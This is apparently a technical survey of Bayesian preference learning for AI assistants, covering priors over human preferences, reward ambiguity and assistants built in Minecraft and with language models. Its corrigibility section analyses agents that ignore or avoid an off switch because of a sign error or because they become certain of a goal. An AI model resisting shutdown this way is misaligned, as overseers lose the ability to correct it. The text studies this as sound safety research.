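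Kosoy and Pathak give alignment as a motivation for this work. When two agents learn about each other, at least one may be unable to include the truth in its prior. Suppose each assumes the other's strategy is on a certain list. A strategy that does well against everything on the list may not be on the list itself, and if both agents use such a strategy, both assumptions are wrong. A program could be in this position when it learns about a person who is getting used to it.

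However, their learner can calculate its reward from each outcome, and the agent in the bandit alignment problem cannot. Nobody has yet combined sets of probabilities for φ with a θ that the agent can learn only by asking.

### A world that does not fit

In the Beta-Bernoulli problem, the agent can store everything it has learned in 64 counts, even though the parameters have infinite entropy. The real world has no such summary, so a real agent has to choose what to learn and what to remember.

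In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) treat what the agent retains about the environment and what it tries to learn as two separate design decisions. The agent retains information about an *environment proxy*, a simplified version of the environment. It tries to learn a *learning target*, which should require only a modest amount of information and enable the agent to act well. Without a target, an agent that collects information indiscriminately can watch a television showing static indefinitely, because every new frame is unpredictable. Lu and colleagues quote Ronald Howard's 1966 remark that losing a fortune on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally informative if they are equally probable.

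Suppose a city has an unlimited list of couriers, with on-time rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the program knows that the owner wants morning deliveries. No finite amount of information identifies the best courier. But if the target is the first courier on the list with a rate of at least 0.9, the program needs only 3.3 nats on average to identify it. Such a courier delivers 95 per cent of parcels on time on average, so the program loses about 0.05 per parcel. Raising the threshold to 0.99 increases the information needed to 5.6 nats and reduces the loss to 0.005.

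Lu and colleagues' regret bound has a term for each side of this trade-off:

Regret(T) ≤ √(information in the target × sum of the information ratios) + regret of acting on the target

The first term has the same form as Jeon and Van Roy's general bound. Their agent in effect takes all of φ and θ as its target, so it asks questions whose answers cannot affect any decision. The second term is the loss from choosing a less demanding target. It grows with the number of parcels, so a longer horizon justifies a more demanding target. In *Deciding What to Learn* (2021), the agent chooses its own target by making this trade-off. *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2021) combines that choice with information-directed sampling.

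A small agent can do reasonably well even in a world it cannot represent. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) analyzes an agent that reduces its history to one of a limited number of internal states. Histories that call for different actions may lead to the same state. The *distortion* is the largest difference in an action's value between histories that the agent cannot tell apart. The agent's average loss per step eventually falls to at most four times the distortion. How long this takes depends on the number of internal states, the number of actions and the time needed to evaluate a good simple policy, but not on how complex the environment is.

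They illustrate this with a service station that handles one customer at a time. Each customer pays a dollar on arrival. Slow service is free and finishes within a step half the time, while fast service always takes one step and costs 50 cents. The number of new customers depends on the station's reputation, meaning the longest of its last twelve waits. The agent's internal state records only whether a customer is present, not the station's reputation. Always using fast service earns 50 cents per step, which is the most possible.

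Two simpler agents kept using slow service throughout the simulations. One assumed that the arrival rate was fixed. The other tested whether using fast service a little more often would help, but it didn't, because one long wait among twelve customers is enough to spoil the station's reputation. Even with fast service a tenth of the time, the chance that all twelve customers are finished in one step is below one in a thousand. Dong and colleagues' agent starts with optimistic estimates and lowers them only with experience, so it tried fast service for long enough to discover the benefit.

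### Why a small agent keeps learning

In 2024, Javed and Sutton proposed the *big world hypothesis*, that the world is orders of magnitude larger than any agent. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that, as a result, the agent perceives the world as ever-changing. The world can appear this way even if φ is fixed.

Suppose a courier delivers 90 per cent of its parcels on time in the north of a city and 60 per cent in the south, and neither rate ever changes. Orders come from the north for a few months, then from the south. A program with room for two pairs of counts learns both rates and keeps them. If a program has room for only one pair and no record of the district, the courier's rate will appear to keep changing. If this program pools all its data, it will forecast about 75 per cent, which is wrong in both districts. It does better to discount old parcels and relearn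 the rate after every move. The order of the data therefore matters for a small agent even when the parameter is fixed, though it wouldn't for an agent with enough memory.

*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon, Lewandowski and Van Roy, 2024) makes this precise by limiting how much information an agent's memory can hold about its past. The environment is non-stationary for that agent if new observations always keep providing information about the future that its memory lacks. The agent's prediction error then splits into *forgetting*, the useful information it throws out, and *implasticity*, the useful information it sees but fails to take in. An agent that stops updating in such an environment always has some error from implasticity. The best agent with limited memory therefore never stops learning, with some exceptions. If every part of the past is equally informative about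 the future, the agent gains nothing by replacing old information with new.

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a larger agent could not know its environment fully, because an agent is part of its environment and so is always smaller than it. The paper models the agent as a program running inside a larger computation, and proves that the agent is suboptimal if it stops learning. But the theorem applies to an agent whose objective, called interactivity, rewards behavior that is complex yet predictable from past experience. Such an agent has to keep changing to score well. The theorem does not show that a program delivering parcels must keep learning forever, because whether it must depends on the city.

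### The person's ignorance and the agent's

The shop owner who had the two couriers' rates the wrong way round was ignorant in a much more ordinary sense. One sentence would have corrected her, and she would then have chosen courier A instead of courier B with the same preferences. Her ignorance therefore belongs in the response model. Until somebody corrects her, her choice of B is evidence that she wants morning deliveries, but afterwards it would be evidence that she doesn't.

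No sentence would do the same for an agent that has too little memory to represent its world, because storing a new fact would displace another. This limit changes what the agent should try to learn, though not what the owner's choices mean. Since the value of a courier depends on θ, the agent has to learn something about the owner before it can tell which facts about couriers are worth keeping.

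People have this limit too, and much of an agent's ignorance is as easy to correct as the owner's. A program may not know which courier is a fraud, just as a new employee may not, and an adviser can help both. The two kinds of ignorance call for different actions, and the bandit alignment problem allows only some of them, since its agent can ask the person questions but cannot tell the person anything.

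If the program were given an action that informs the owner, it could correct her beliefs about the couriers only as far as its own beliefs are right. If it tells her that courier A delivers 60 per cent of its parcels on time, when A would deliver 75 per cent with half the load, she may come to share the mistake, and her choices will then fit the program's model perfectly.

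## Where does the prior over preferences come from, and what if it is wrong?

If a designer gives the shop's program a poor prior for φ, deliveries will usually correct it. The program has to estimate how often a courier arrives by noon, and it observes whether each delivery does. A poor prior for θ is harder to correct because nobody can observe preferences directly. The program observes only answers and choices, and it needs a response model to turn them into evidence about preferences.

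Suppose the program assumes, as in Jeon and Van Roy's example, that the probability of a yes equals θ. The owner's true θ is 0.2, so she mostly wants afternoon deliveries. But she is polite, and she says yes half the times she would otherwise say no. Her probability of a yes is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. From almost any prior, the program will settle on θ = 0.6, with a posterior standard deviation of about 0.015 after a thousand answers. It will estimate that a courier who delivers by noon nine times in ten is worth 0.58 per parcel, but the true value is 0.26. A courier who delivers by noon one time in ten would truly be worth 0.74.

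More questions of the same kind won't expose the mistake, because the program predicts 60 per cent yeses and gets them. Other evidence, such as the owner's complaints, would help only if the program's assumptions about how complaints depend on θ were correct.

### What behavior leaves open

Some uncertainty remains even with a correct response model. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers an observer who has unlimited data on a person's behavior and knows exactly how the person turns rewards into choices. This observer still cannot distinguish the true reward r from any other of the form

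r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

where Φ is any function of the state and s′ is the next state. Added up along a path, the extra terms cancel on average, except for Φ of the starting state, which no action can change. The two rewards therefore recommend the same behavior. They may recommend different behavior if the observer carries r′ over to a new environment, where the same actions lead to different states.

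An incomplete description of the person's situation adds to the problem. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, points out that an apparent preference for staying home may reflect childcare duties or a lack of usable transport. A program that leaves out these constraints will treat their effects as preferences.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note that an observer can resolve the ambiguity over Φ by watching a person who acts optimally in enough different environments. They describe a worse ambiguity when the person makes mistakes and the observer doesn't know what kind.

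### A maximizer and a minimizer

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into behavior and includes all of the person's biases and errors. Even if an observer can predict everything the person will do, it still has to work out which pair (p, R) produces this behavior.

Any reward function can fit the observed behavior, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behavior. Less trivial planners cause the same problem. Suppose three shop owners know that courier A delivers 90 per cent of its parcels by noon and courier B delivers 20 per cent.

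| Owner | Value of a morning delivery | Value of an afternoon delivery | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | How the owner chooses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | +1 | −1 | 0.8 | −0.6 | Highest value | A |
| Minimizer | −1 | +1 | −0.8 | 0.6 | Lowest value | A |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Habitually takes the more punctual courier | A |

The three owners would still agree if there were fifty couriers with different rates. But a program serving the maximizer should use A, and one serving the minimizer should use B. If it mistakes one owner for the other, it loses 1.4 per parcel, the most it could lose. Choosing between A and B by coin toss for each parcel would lose 0.7 on average with either owner.

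That is an instance of a general result that Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier work on corrupted rewards. Whatever an agent does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible regret. Watching the person cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with the person's behavior.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Nobody believes in the minimizer, so an obvious response is to give simpler explanations a higher prior probability. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. By this measure, the minimizer is about as simple as the maximizer, since turning one into the other takes only two minus signs. If the minus signs make the program two bits longer, and each extra bit halves the prior probability, the maximizer starts out four times as probable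 as the minimizer. The owner's choices never change this ratio, because both explanations predict every choice equally well.

Other bad explanations are simple too. In one, the owner gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she does, and her planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward. An agent that accepts this explanation will conclude that she never makes a mistake, and that if she forgets to send a parcel, she wanted to forget. The explanation is hardly longer than a description of her behavior, and no other explanation can be much shorter, because it also has to generate that behavior.

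Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that a sensible explanation would be longer, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's biases would have to include such details. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them.

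This last step is a conjecture and the weakest part of the argument. If people's real goals and habits produce their behavior, a description of those goals and habits might also be the shortest description of the behavior. A similar argument would suggest that simplicity cannot separate the laws of physics from the state in which the universe began, which most physicists would find hard to accept. But the minimizer does not depend on the conjecture, because reversing both signs in the true explanation leaves its length about the same.

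### The prior inside the update rule

A Bayesian agent that is unsure how people make decisions needs a prior over planners as well as one over rewards. The probability of the observed behavior π given a reward R is then

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p)

The left side is the response model, and the agent cannot calculate it without P(p). Suppose a program assigns probability q to its owner being a maximizer and 1 − q to her being a minimizer, and assigns equal probabilities to her wanting mornings and afternoons. After she chooses the punctual courier once, its probability that she wants mornings is q, and after a thousand such choices it is still q. The program's conclusion about her wishes therefore depends entirely on what the designer assumed about her rationality.

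That is why Armstrong, in *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, located nearly all the difficulty in the update rule rather than the prior. The usual assumption that people's errors are random is precise but false. People actually have an imperfect idea of what they want and are biased in pursuing it, but that description is too vague to use until somebody specifies the imperfections, the biases, and what still counts as the same person after, say, brain surgery. Armstrong thinks the agent needs a joint prior over rewards and behavior, which amounts to the assumptions that could not be derived from simplicity.

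Those assumptions might not need to be very detailed. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions that do not come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a minimal set will let an agent infer the rest from data. In the example with q, a designer who is 99 per cent sure that people are not minimizers has solved most of the problem.

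Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the average regret of people who are still learning tends to zero. This already rules out the minimizer, whose regret grows in proportion to time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who copies the person's last choice loses at most one unit more than the upper bound on the person's own total regret. The assumption is therefore enough for following the person, but not for improving on her choices. It also requires her mistakes to fade with experience, so it does not hold if she has lasting biases.

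Under their stronger assumption, which ties the frequency of mistakes to the size of the loss, the difference in value between A and B is eventually

R(A) − R(B) = ln(share of A / share of B) / β

If the owner picks A 95 times and B 5 times, the difference in value between A and B is 2.9 for β = 1 but only 1.0 for β = 3. The choices determine only the product of β and this difference, so the designer has to supply β.

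A detailed assumption can also do harm if it is wrong. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites findings that inferences from behavior can be very sensitive to errors in the assumed decision rule. Its method uses cases with known rewards to learn how rewards and behavior are connected, much as Reddy and colleagues used landing tasks with known goals. This is a sensible way to replace an assumption with data, but somebody has to know the rewards in those cases, and people may behave differently in others.

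### A sign error and an off switch

Designers can also make mistakes in the part of the model that the agent doesn't question. In the bandit alignment problem, the agent is unsure of θ but certain of the formula that turns θ into a reward. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, works out what happens when that formula contains an error. (CIRL is the original name for assistance games.)

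In Carey's example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a gamble worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 or −50. The person recommends one of them. One time in ten, a programming mistake has reversed a sign, and the agent believes the gamble is worth 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. This agent prefers the gamble for either value of θ, so the recommendation does not change its choice.

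| Agent's formula | θ | Probability | What the agent does | True reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0.45 | Gambles | 2 | 0.90 |
| Correct | 1 | 0.45 | Plays safe | 1 | 0.45 |
| Wrong sign | 0 | 0.05 | Gambles | 2 | 0.10 |
| Wrong sign | 1 | 0.05 | Gambles | −50 | −2.50 |

The 5 per cent chance of losing 50 contributes −2.5 to the game's expected value. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the expected value is negative whatever the person does, and it is −1.05 with good advice.

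An off switch that the person can use once the agent has started to gamble does not help. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty agent expects 2 or 54 from carrying on, so it ignores the order. The off-switch game results assumed that the agent has the correct posterior over the value of its action. The faulty agent can learn from the shutdown order that θ is 1, but this only makes the gamble look better to it.

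If the programmers instead force the agent to obey the switch, the person can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown whenever the agent gambles, which gives an expected value of 0.9. But if the agent can avoid the switch and still gamble, it does so, and the expected value returns to −2.5. Carey also considers rewarding the agent for shutting down. A large reward makes the correct agent shut down too, so the game's expected value is 0. A reward equal to what the agent would otherwise expect works only if avoiding the switch leaves the agent worse off. If avoiding it brings even a tiny gain, the faulty agent will do so.

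The size of the loss depends on invented numbers. If the sign error occurred less than 5.9 per cent of the time, the game would be worth playing, though the ordinary off switch would still be useless against the error. A little doubt about the formula would also change the result. Suppose the faulty agent gave the correct sign a probability of 1 per cent and believed that the person recommends the wrong action one time in two hundred. A recommendation to play safe would then raise the probability of the correct sign to about one half, and the agent would play safe.

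This remedy works only for errors the designer has thought of. Carey replies that an agent protected this way would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a wrong model to future work.

Checking the agent's predictions is not a complete safeguard either. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proposed an agent that obeys for a trial period and afterwards acts on its own judgement only if its model has predicted the person's instructions well. Carey imagines a person who always chooses the better of two actions, and an agent that represents both as a single action. The agent predicts every instruction and passes the test, but then always performs the worse action, so it never shuts down if shutting down is the better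 one.

### After the agent has finished learning

An agent also has less reason to defer to its owner as it learns, because in the off-switch game an agent that is certain gains nothing by waiting. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains this objection, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised against Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. In its example, an AI built to serve human preferences is certain that it should fill the universe with paperclips but uncertain which color people like best.

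The objection applies even before the agent has finished learning. Suppose an agent considers three goals equally likely. Pursuing the right one is worth 10, and pursuing either of the others is worth 0. People know the right goal but are less capable, and would achieve 6 on their own. Guessing now is worth 3.3 on average, so the agent would rather shut down than guess. But it can also watch people until it knows the goal and then pursue it, which is worth 10 minus the value lost to the delay. If the delay loses less than 4, the agent does best to resist being shut down.

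A defender of assistance games can answer that the agent is right to resist, because people would get 10 instead of 6. The problem arises if the true goal is a fourth one that is not on the agent's list. When people try to stop the agent, it treats their behavior as evidence about which of the three goals is correct, then continues to pursue whichever fits best. A commenter on the forum post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* argues that deference fails after full updating because the prior over values or the model of people is wrong, and that certainty does no harm to an agent with a correct model.

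That answer is correct, but it makes deference much less attractive. An off switch is most useful when the designers have made a mistake, and an agent that defers only because it is uncertain stops deferring once it becomes certain of the wrong thing. A real agent never finishes updating, but the uncertainty that remains does not help much. After a thousand answers, the program with the polite owner still has some uncertainty about θ, but almost all of its probability is close to 0.6.

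A milder case arises in the post when the off-switch game runs for a hundred rounds. An agent told to shut down after its first proposal may still have a better idea, so instead of shutting down it does nothing for the rest of that round and proposes something else in the next. Letting the person reply "wait" as well as "shut down" solves this, because the agent can then take "shut down" to mean that none of its ideas is worth trying. Disobedient agents in the post's games mostly paused or acted cautiously, and rarely did what the person had just forbidden. This is reassuring about those games, but none of the agents in them had a sign error.

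Other proposals make an agent obedient without relying on its uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) starts with an agent that can refuse any correction without penalty, so it has no reason to prevent people from trying to correct it. The designers then change its goal so that it still chooses the actions that would be best if it were going to refuse corrections, but accepts them instead. This is meant to work for any goal, including a mistaken one.

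### When one number is too few

The bandit alignment problem and the assistance game both express what a person wants as a single number. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that this is too narrow, because people may be unable to rank some options and may want some things to take priority over any amount of others.

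Suppose the shop's owner cares about punctuality and about how well couriers pay their drivers, but has no fixed way of trading one off against the other. Courier A scores 3 points higher than the alternative on punctuality and 2 points lower on pay. If she is forced to choose, she applies whatever weights come to mind. Benavoli and colleagues model the weight on punctuality as a random draw from a Beta distribution. She picks A whenever that weight is above 0.4, which happens about 84 per cent of the time if the distribution has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.1.

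She has made no mistakes, but a program that assumes a single utility will conclude that she makes one 16 per cent of the time. If it also treats its estimate of her utility as certain, it has no reason to consult her. If A were better by 0.8 on punctuality and by 0.2 on pay, the average advantage would still be 0.5, but she would choose A every time.

As a remedy, Benavoli and colleagues let the person answer that she can't choose, and have the program learn several utilities at once. With a simulated person, they recovered two utilities from a hundred choices, though only up to changes that wouldn't affect any choice. In their model with several utilities, a rational person's judgement is again never worse than the robot's decision. They also criticize the usual way of training language models, in which people must pick the better of two answers.

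The case for allowing incomplete answers is strong, since the change is easy to make and forced choices lose information. But "I can't choose" may also mean that the owner sees hardly any difference between the couriers. Benavoli and colleagues have a separate model for that case, so the program still has to determine which response model applies. And if neither courier is better on both counts, somebody still has to decide which one gets the parcel.

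The argument about priority concerns shutdown. A utility is *Archimedean* if enough of a lesser good always outweighs a greater one. Suppose a designer gives a robot a bonus of 100 for obeying an order to shut down, and each task it could finish by disobeying is worth 30. The robot obeys with three tasks left, because 90 is less than 100, but disobeys with four. No finite bonus is large enough for every number of tasks. An infinite bonus would make the robot useless, because infinity plus 30 equals infinity plus 10, so the robot could not tell a good task from a poor one.

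Benavoli and colleagues instead use a *lexicographic* utility, in which the robot first compares options by whether they comply with the person's instruction about shutdown, and considers the tasks only to break ties. The comparison has to include the instruction, since a robot that simply preferred being off would switch itself off. They advise designers to build this ranking in, because a robot may fail to learn it from data. If the data do not record whether the person had asked for a shutdown, the robot will learn to prefer whichever outcome was more common.

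*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* also ranks deference first, followed by keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and, last, the task. It enforces this order by spacing the weights apart and capping the task reward. If the total reward from all tasks can never exceed 90, a bonus of 100 for deferring always outweighs it, so shutdown can take strict priority without infinitely large weights.

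Lexicographic priorities are also awkward under uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with "do not kill" at the top of its list could never drive a car, since every trip has some chance of killing someone. They consider shutdown easier because the instruction is clear, and in their model the robot either complies or doesn't. But a real program might reduce its chance of missing a shutdown order from one in a billion to zero by checking the line all day. If it compares those probabilities first, it will do that and never send a parcel. With a finite bonus of 1,000 for compliance, the same improvement would be worth only a millionth of a unit, and the program would send the parcels.

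## Does the approach work beyond small models?

The shop's program can store everything it has learned in a few tables of counts. An assistant that helps someone build a house or write software faces more possible wishes than any computer could list, so it has to approximate the posterior. Researchers have built assistants that approximate a posterior over unknown preferences, and some of them clearly help. But these assistants put no prior on the environment, so they test only half of what Jeon and Van Roy proposed.

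### A building assistant in Minecraft

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a version of Minecraft, a block-building video game. The person sees a blueprint of a house, which the assistant has to infer from the person's actions. The house fits in a grid of 1,100 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than twenty goals. The design is θ, and a dataset of houses serves as the prior. The assistant knows the rules of the game, so it is uncertain about the next state only because it can't predict what the person will do.

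Placing or removing a block earns +1 if it brings the building closer to the design and −1 if it moves the building further away. If an assistant believes with probability p that a block is right for an empty cell, its expected reward for placing that block is 2p − 1. Unless it would learn something from the person's reaction, it should wait until p is above one half. This helps explain why PPO, a standard algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error, did badly. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

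AssistanceZero separates inferring the goal from acting on it. A single neural network reads the history so far and predicts the block type in each cell of the finished house, the person's next action, the reward still to come and the assistant's best move. The block-type predictions take the place of the posterior. During training, the program repeatedly draws a house from the dataset, has a simulated person and the assistant build it, and scores the network by the log-probability it gave to the true design. Bayes' rule gives the predictions with the best average score, so the network learns to approximate the posterior without calculating it. The network predicts separate probabilities for each cell, which are enough to calculate the expected reward because rewards add up block by block.

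During training, the program chooses its moves by tree search. It simulates many sequences of moves, using the network to predict the person's actions and the rewards, and favors the moves that lead to the most reward. The network then learns to imitate the search, which improves the next search. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go this way.

The simulated person is the response model. To choose one, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in eighteen sessions and compared eight models with them. Real people finished 25 per cent of a house in three minutes. Models that simply maximized reward finished about 80 per cent, and models that only imitated people finished 10 per cent or less, apparently because small errors piled up. A model that combined imitation with tree search finished 26 per cent and also predicted people's actions well. With this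 simulated person, the results were:

| Assistant | House finished | Person's building actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict a builder's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, then trained to imitate an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a separate test with a simulated person trained only by imitation, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house, while the best of four versions of PPO built 7 per cent.

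Real people then built the same house alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the imitating assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several liked that it learned from corrections, such as when someone removed a block or two from a wall that was too high and it removed the rest.

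The study is good evidence that a program can handle an enormous number of goals well enough to be useful, although it offers no guarantee on regret like the one Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved for assistance games. It is weaker evidence against the usual ways of training assistants, because the imitating assistant learned from only nine sessions of expert help and the study left out full training from human feedback. Laidlaw and colleagues omitted that training because more than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and a judge could hardly tell whether a step left was better than a step up.

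### One round of reasoning instead of a full plan

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) replaces long-range planning with a short chain of reasoning about what each player expects of the other. Its robot knows how the environment works, has a prior over a short list of goals, and updates that prior exactly.

In their example, two blocks already stand one on top of the other. The person adds a third and the robot adds a fourth. For the low shape, both new blocks go on the side. For the tall shape, one goes on the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block is worth +1 and each wrong one −1. Suppose the robot gives the low shape a prior probability of 0.2. It reasons as follows:

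1. A person who ignores the robot always starts on the side for the low shape. For the tall shape, either start is equally good, so this person starts on the side half the time.
2. A simple robot would update on that basis. After a block on the side, its probability for the low shape is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3, so it would put its own block on top.
3. A strategic person foresees this, and also allows for some randomness in the simple robot's choice. With the amount of randomness in Lazarski and Fisac's plots, starting on top is worth 1.76 to someone who wants the tall shape, and starting on the side is worth 1.32. For the low shape, the figures are −0.24 and 0.68.
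4. A strategic person therefore starts on top for the tall shape and on the side for the low one. The actual robot assumes it is dealing with such a person, so it takes a block on the side to mean the low shape and finishes that shape.

Whenever the prior for the low shape is below one third, a person who wants that shape can't get it with the simple robot, however rational the robot assumes the person is. If they start on the side, the robot builds the tall shape, and if they start on top, their own move rules out the low shape.

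Lazarski and Fisac prove that their procedure finds an optimal pair of strategies for the whole game if each goal has its own signals and sending them never reduces the reward. The computation is then quick, because the time it takes grows in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has. But the condition is very restrictive. If every goal needs an action that no other goal uses, there can't be more goals than actions, and the Minecraft game has 10⁴⁰⁰ goals but only about 20,000 actions. The paperclip example doesn't meet the condition either, because the person gives up 0.02 in reward to send the signal.

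The approach has been measured only by calculating the robot's beliefs in the block example, for a range of priors and degrees of rationality. No people took part, although the result depends heavily on how people behave. If people act strategically and the prior is 0.2, the new robot earns 2.0 on average and the simple one earns 1.6. If people ignore the robot, the new robot earns only 1.2, because half of those who want the tall shape start on the side and get the low one. The simple robot still earns 1.6. Lazarski and Fisac argue that a robot that responds more to people is easier to control even if its model of them is inaccurate. In this example, that is true only for people who understand the code.

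### Language models that decide when to ask

An assistant that can talk can ask the user questions instead of relying on a code. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a program that keeps a short list of written hypotheses about what the user wants. A language model proposes the hypotheses and scores how well each fits the conversation, and the scores serve as the posterior. To value a question, the program simulates the user's answers under the different hypotheses, revises the scores after each simulated answer, and estimates how good its response would then be. It asks the question only if the expected improvement outweighs the user's effort in reading and answering it.

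Jeon and Van Roy's rule, by contrast, values information about θ even when no answer could change a decision. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing REVOIR with two alternatives on a dataset of ambiguous questions. One valued information for its own sake, and the other kept asking until its uncertainty was low enough. With GPT-5.4-mini as the language model, both alternatives were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR was the only method that adapted by relying on the corrections, and it needed fewer exchanges in total.

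A second test used simulated cooking tasks in which the user had hidden preferences, such as a preference for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of these preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR was also given examples of other users' preferences, which provide information about the prior. Without those examples, it satisfied about 50 per cent, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked one eleventh as many questions.

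All the users in these tests were language models. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was acceptable in 72 of 89 cases, which is decent, but real users may still behave differently. The scores are also only a loose substitute for a posterior. The language model can add a hypothesis halfway through a conversation, whereas under strict Bayesian updating a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Being able to add hypotheses is probably an advantage, since five initial guesses may all be wrong. A clearer weakness is that REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it may stop asking too early, as the knowledge gradient does.

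*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) sorts the facts in user profiles by how general they are and trains a model to ask about the general ones first, such as a favorite genre before a particular artist. The model learns this order from the training data rather than calculating how useful each answer would be.

### Learning from fewer human judgments

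Most language models learn people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose between pairs of responses, the developers fit a reward model to those choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is usually a single best estimate, so the developers don't keep a posterior over what people want.

Some developers keep collecting people's choices as the language model improves. Even then, according to *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025), the usual methods explore only through the randomness in the model's responses. Newer methods deliberately overestimate the reward of responses whose reward is uncertain, so that the model tries them. This kind of optimism never leads the agent to ask a question in the bandit alignment problem, but it can work here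 because people judge the responses themselves, so the model gets feedback on each response it tries.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), by a Google DeepMind team that includes Van Roy, went further and kept an approximate posterior over rewards. The team gave their reward model a hundred small additional networks that start from different random values and learn from the same choices. The networks tend to agree where there is enough data and disagree elsewhere. For each prompt, the language model writes sixteen responses, which form 120 possible pairs, and the program asks people to choose between the two responses on which the networks' predictions vary most. An answer would be informative if half the networks predicted a 0.9 chance of people choosing the first response and half predicted 0.1, but not if they all predicted 0.5, although the average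 is the same. In one example, the program gave low priority to asking people to choose between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and higher priority to asking about "positive" and "Neutral."

With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched standard training on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues expect a million choices to match a billion, but that estimate extends a fitted curve to 5,000 times the largest number of choices they tested. The choices came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, which is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for people. Part of the tenfold reduction came from updating the language model as choices came in, whereas the standard method collected them all first. That change helped a great deal even without any measure of uncertainty.

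The program uses the hundred networks only to choose questions. The language model still learns from one estimate of the reward, so the finished assistant doesn't have the posterior and can't use it to decide when to check with a user.

Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, do put priors on both unknowns. In each episode, their agent follows a fixed baseline policy once and a policy of its own choice once, and a person says which path was better. The agent updates its beliefs about the environment from the states it visits and its beliefs about rewards from the person's choices. It then picks the policy with the highest value of

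expected reward + (λ/2) × expected information

where λ sets the weight on information. This is a sum instead of the ratio that Jeon and Van Roy use. In large problems, the agent seeks information about a simplified environment, which treats possibilities with nearly the same value as one. For S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, Qi and colleagues state that Bayesian regret over T episodes is of order H²√(SAT), up to logarithmic factors.

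That would be a better rate than the one Jeon and Van Roy proved, but for an easier problem. The person answers a question in every episode, and regret doesn't include the person's time or the reward lost on the baseline run.

The result also assumes that the posterior converges to the true environment, including its rewards. Comparisons generally can't achieve this because they reveal only differences in reward, though those differences are enough to find the best policy. The proof also has a more serious gap. Its information term includes what the agent would learn from seeing the rewards. The agent never sees them, but the proof bounds the total as if the agent had recorded them. Information the agent never records can be counted again in every episode, so the bound doesn't follow.

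A version of the algorithm that needs less computation adds a bonus for steps where the posterior is most uncertain, which lets ordinary reinforcement learning software find the policy. Qi and colleagues give only theoretical arguments for both versions.

| Work | Prior over preferences | How it obtains the posterior | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues | A dataset of houses | A network predicts each block | Known rules |
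| Lazarski and Fisac | A short list of goals | Exact updating | Known |
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | Hypotheses from a language model | Scores from a language model | No prior |
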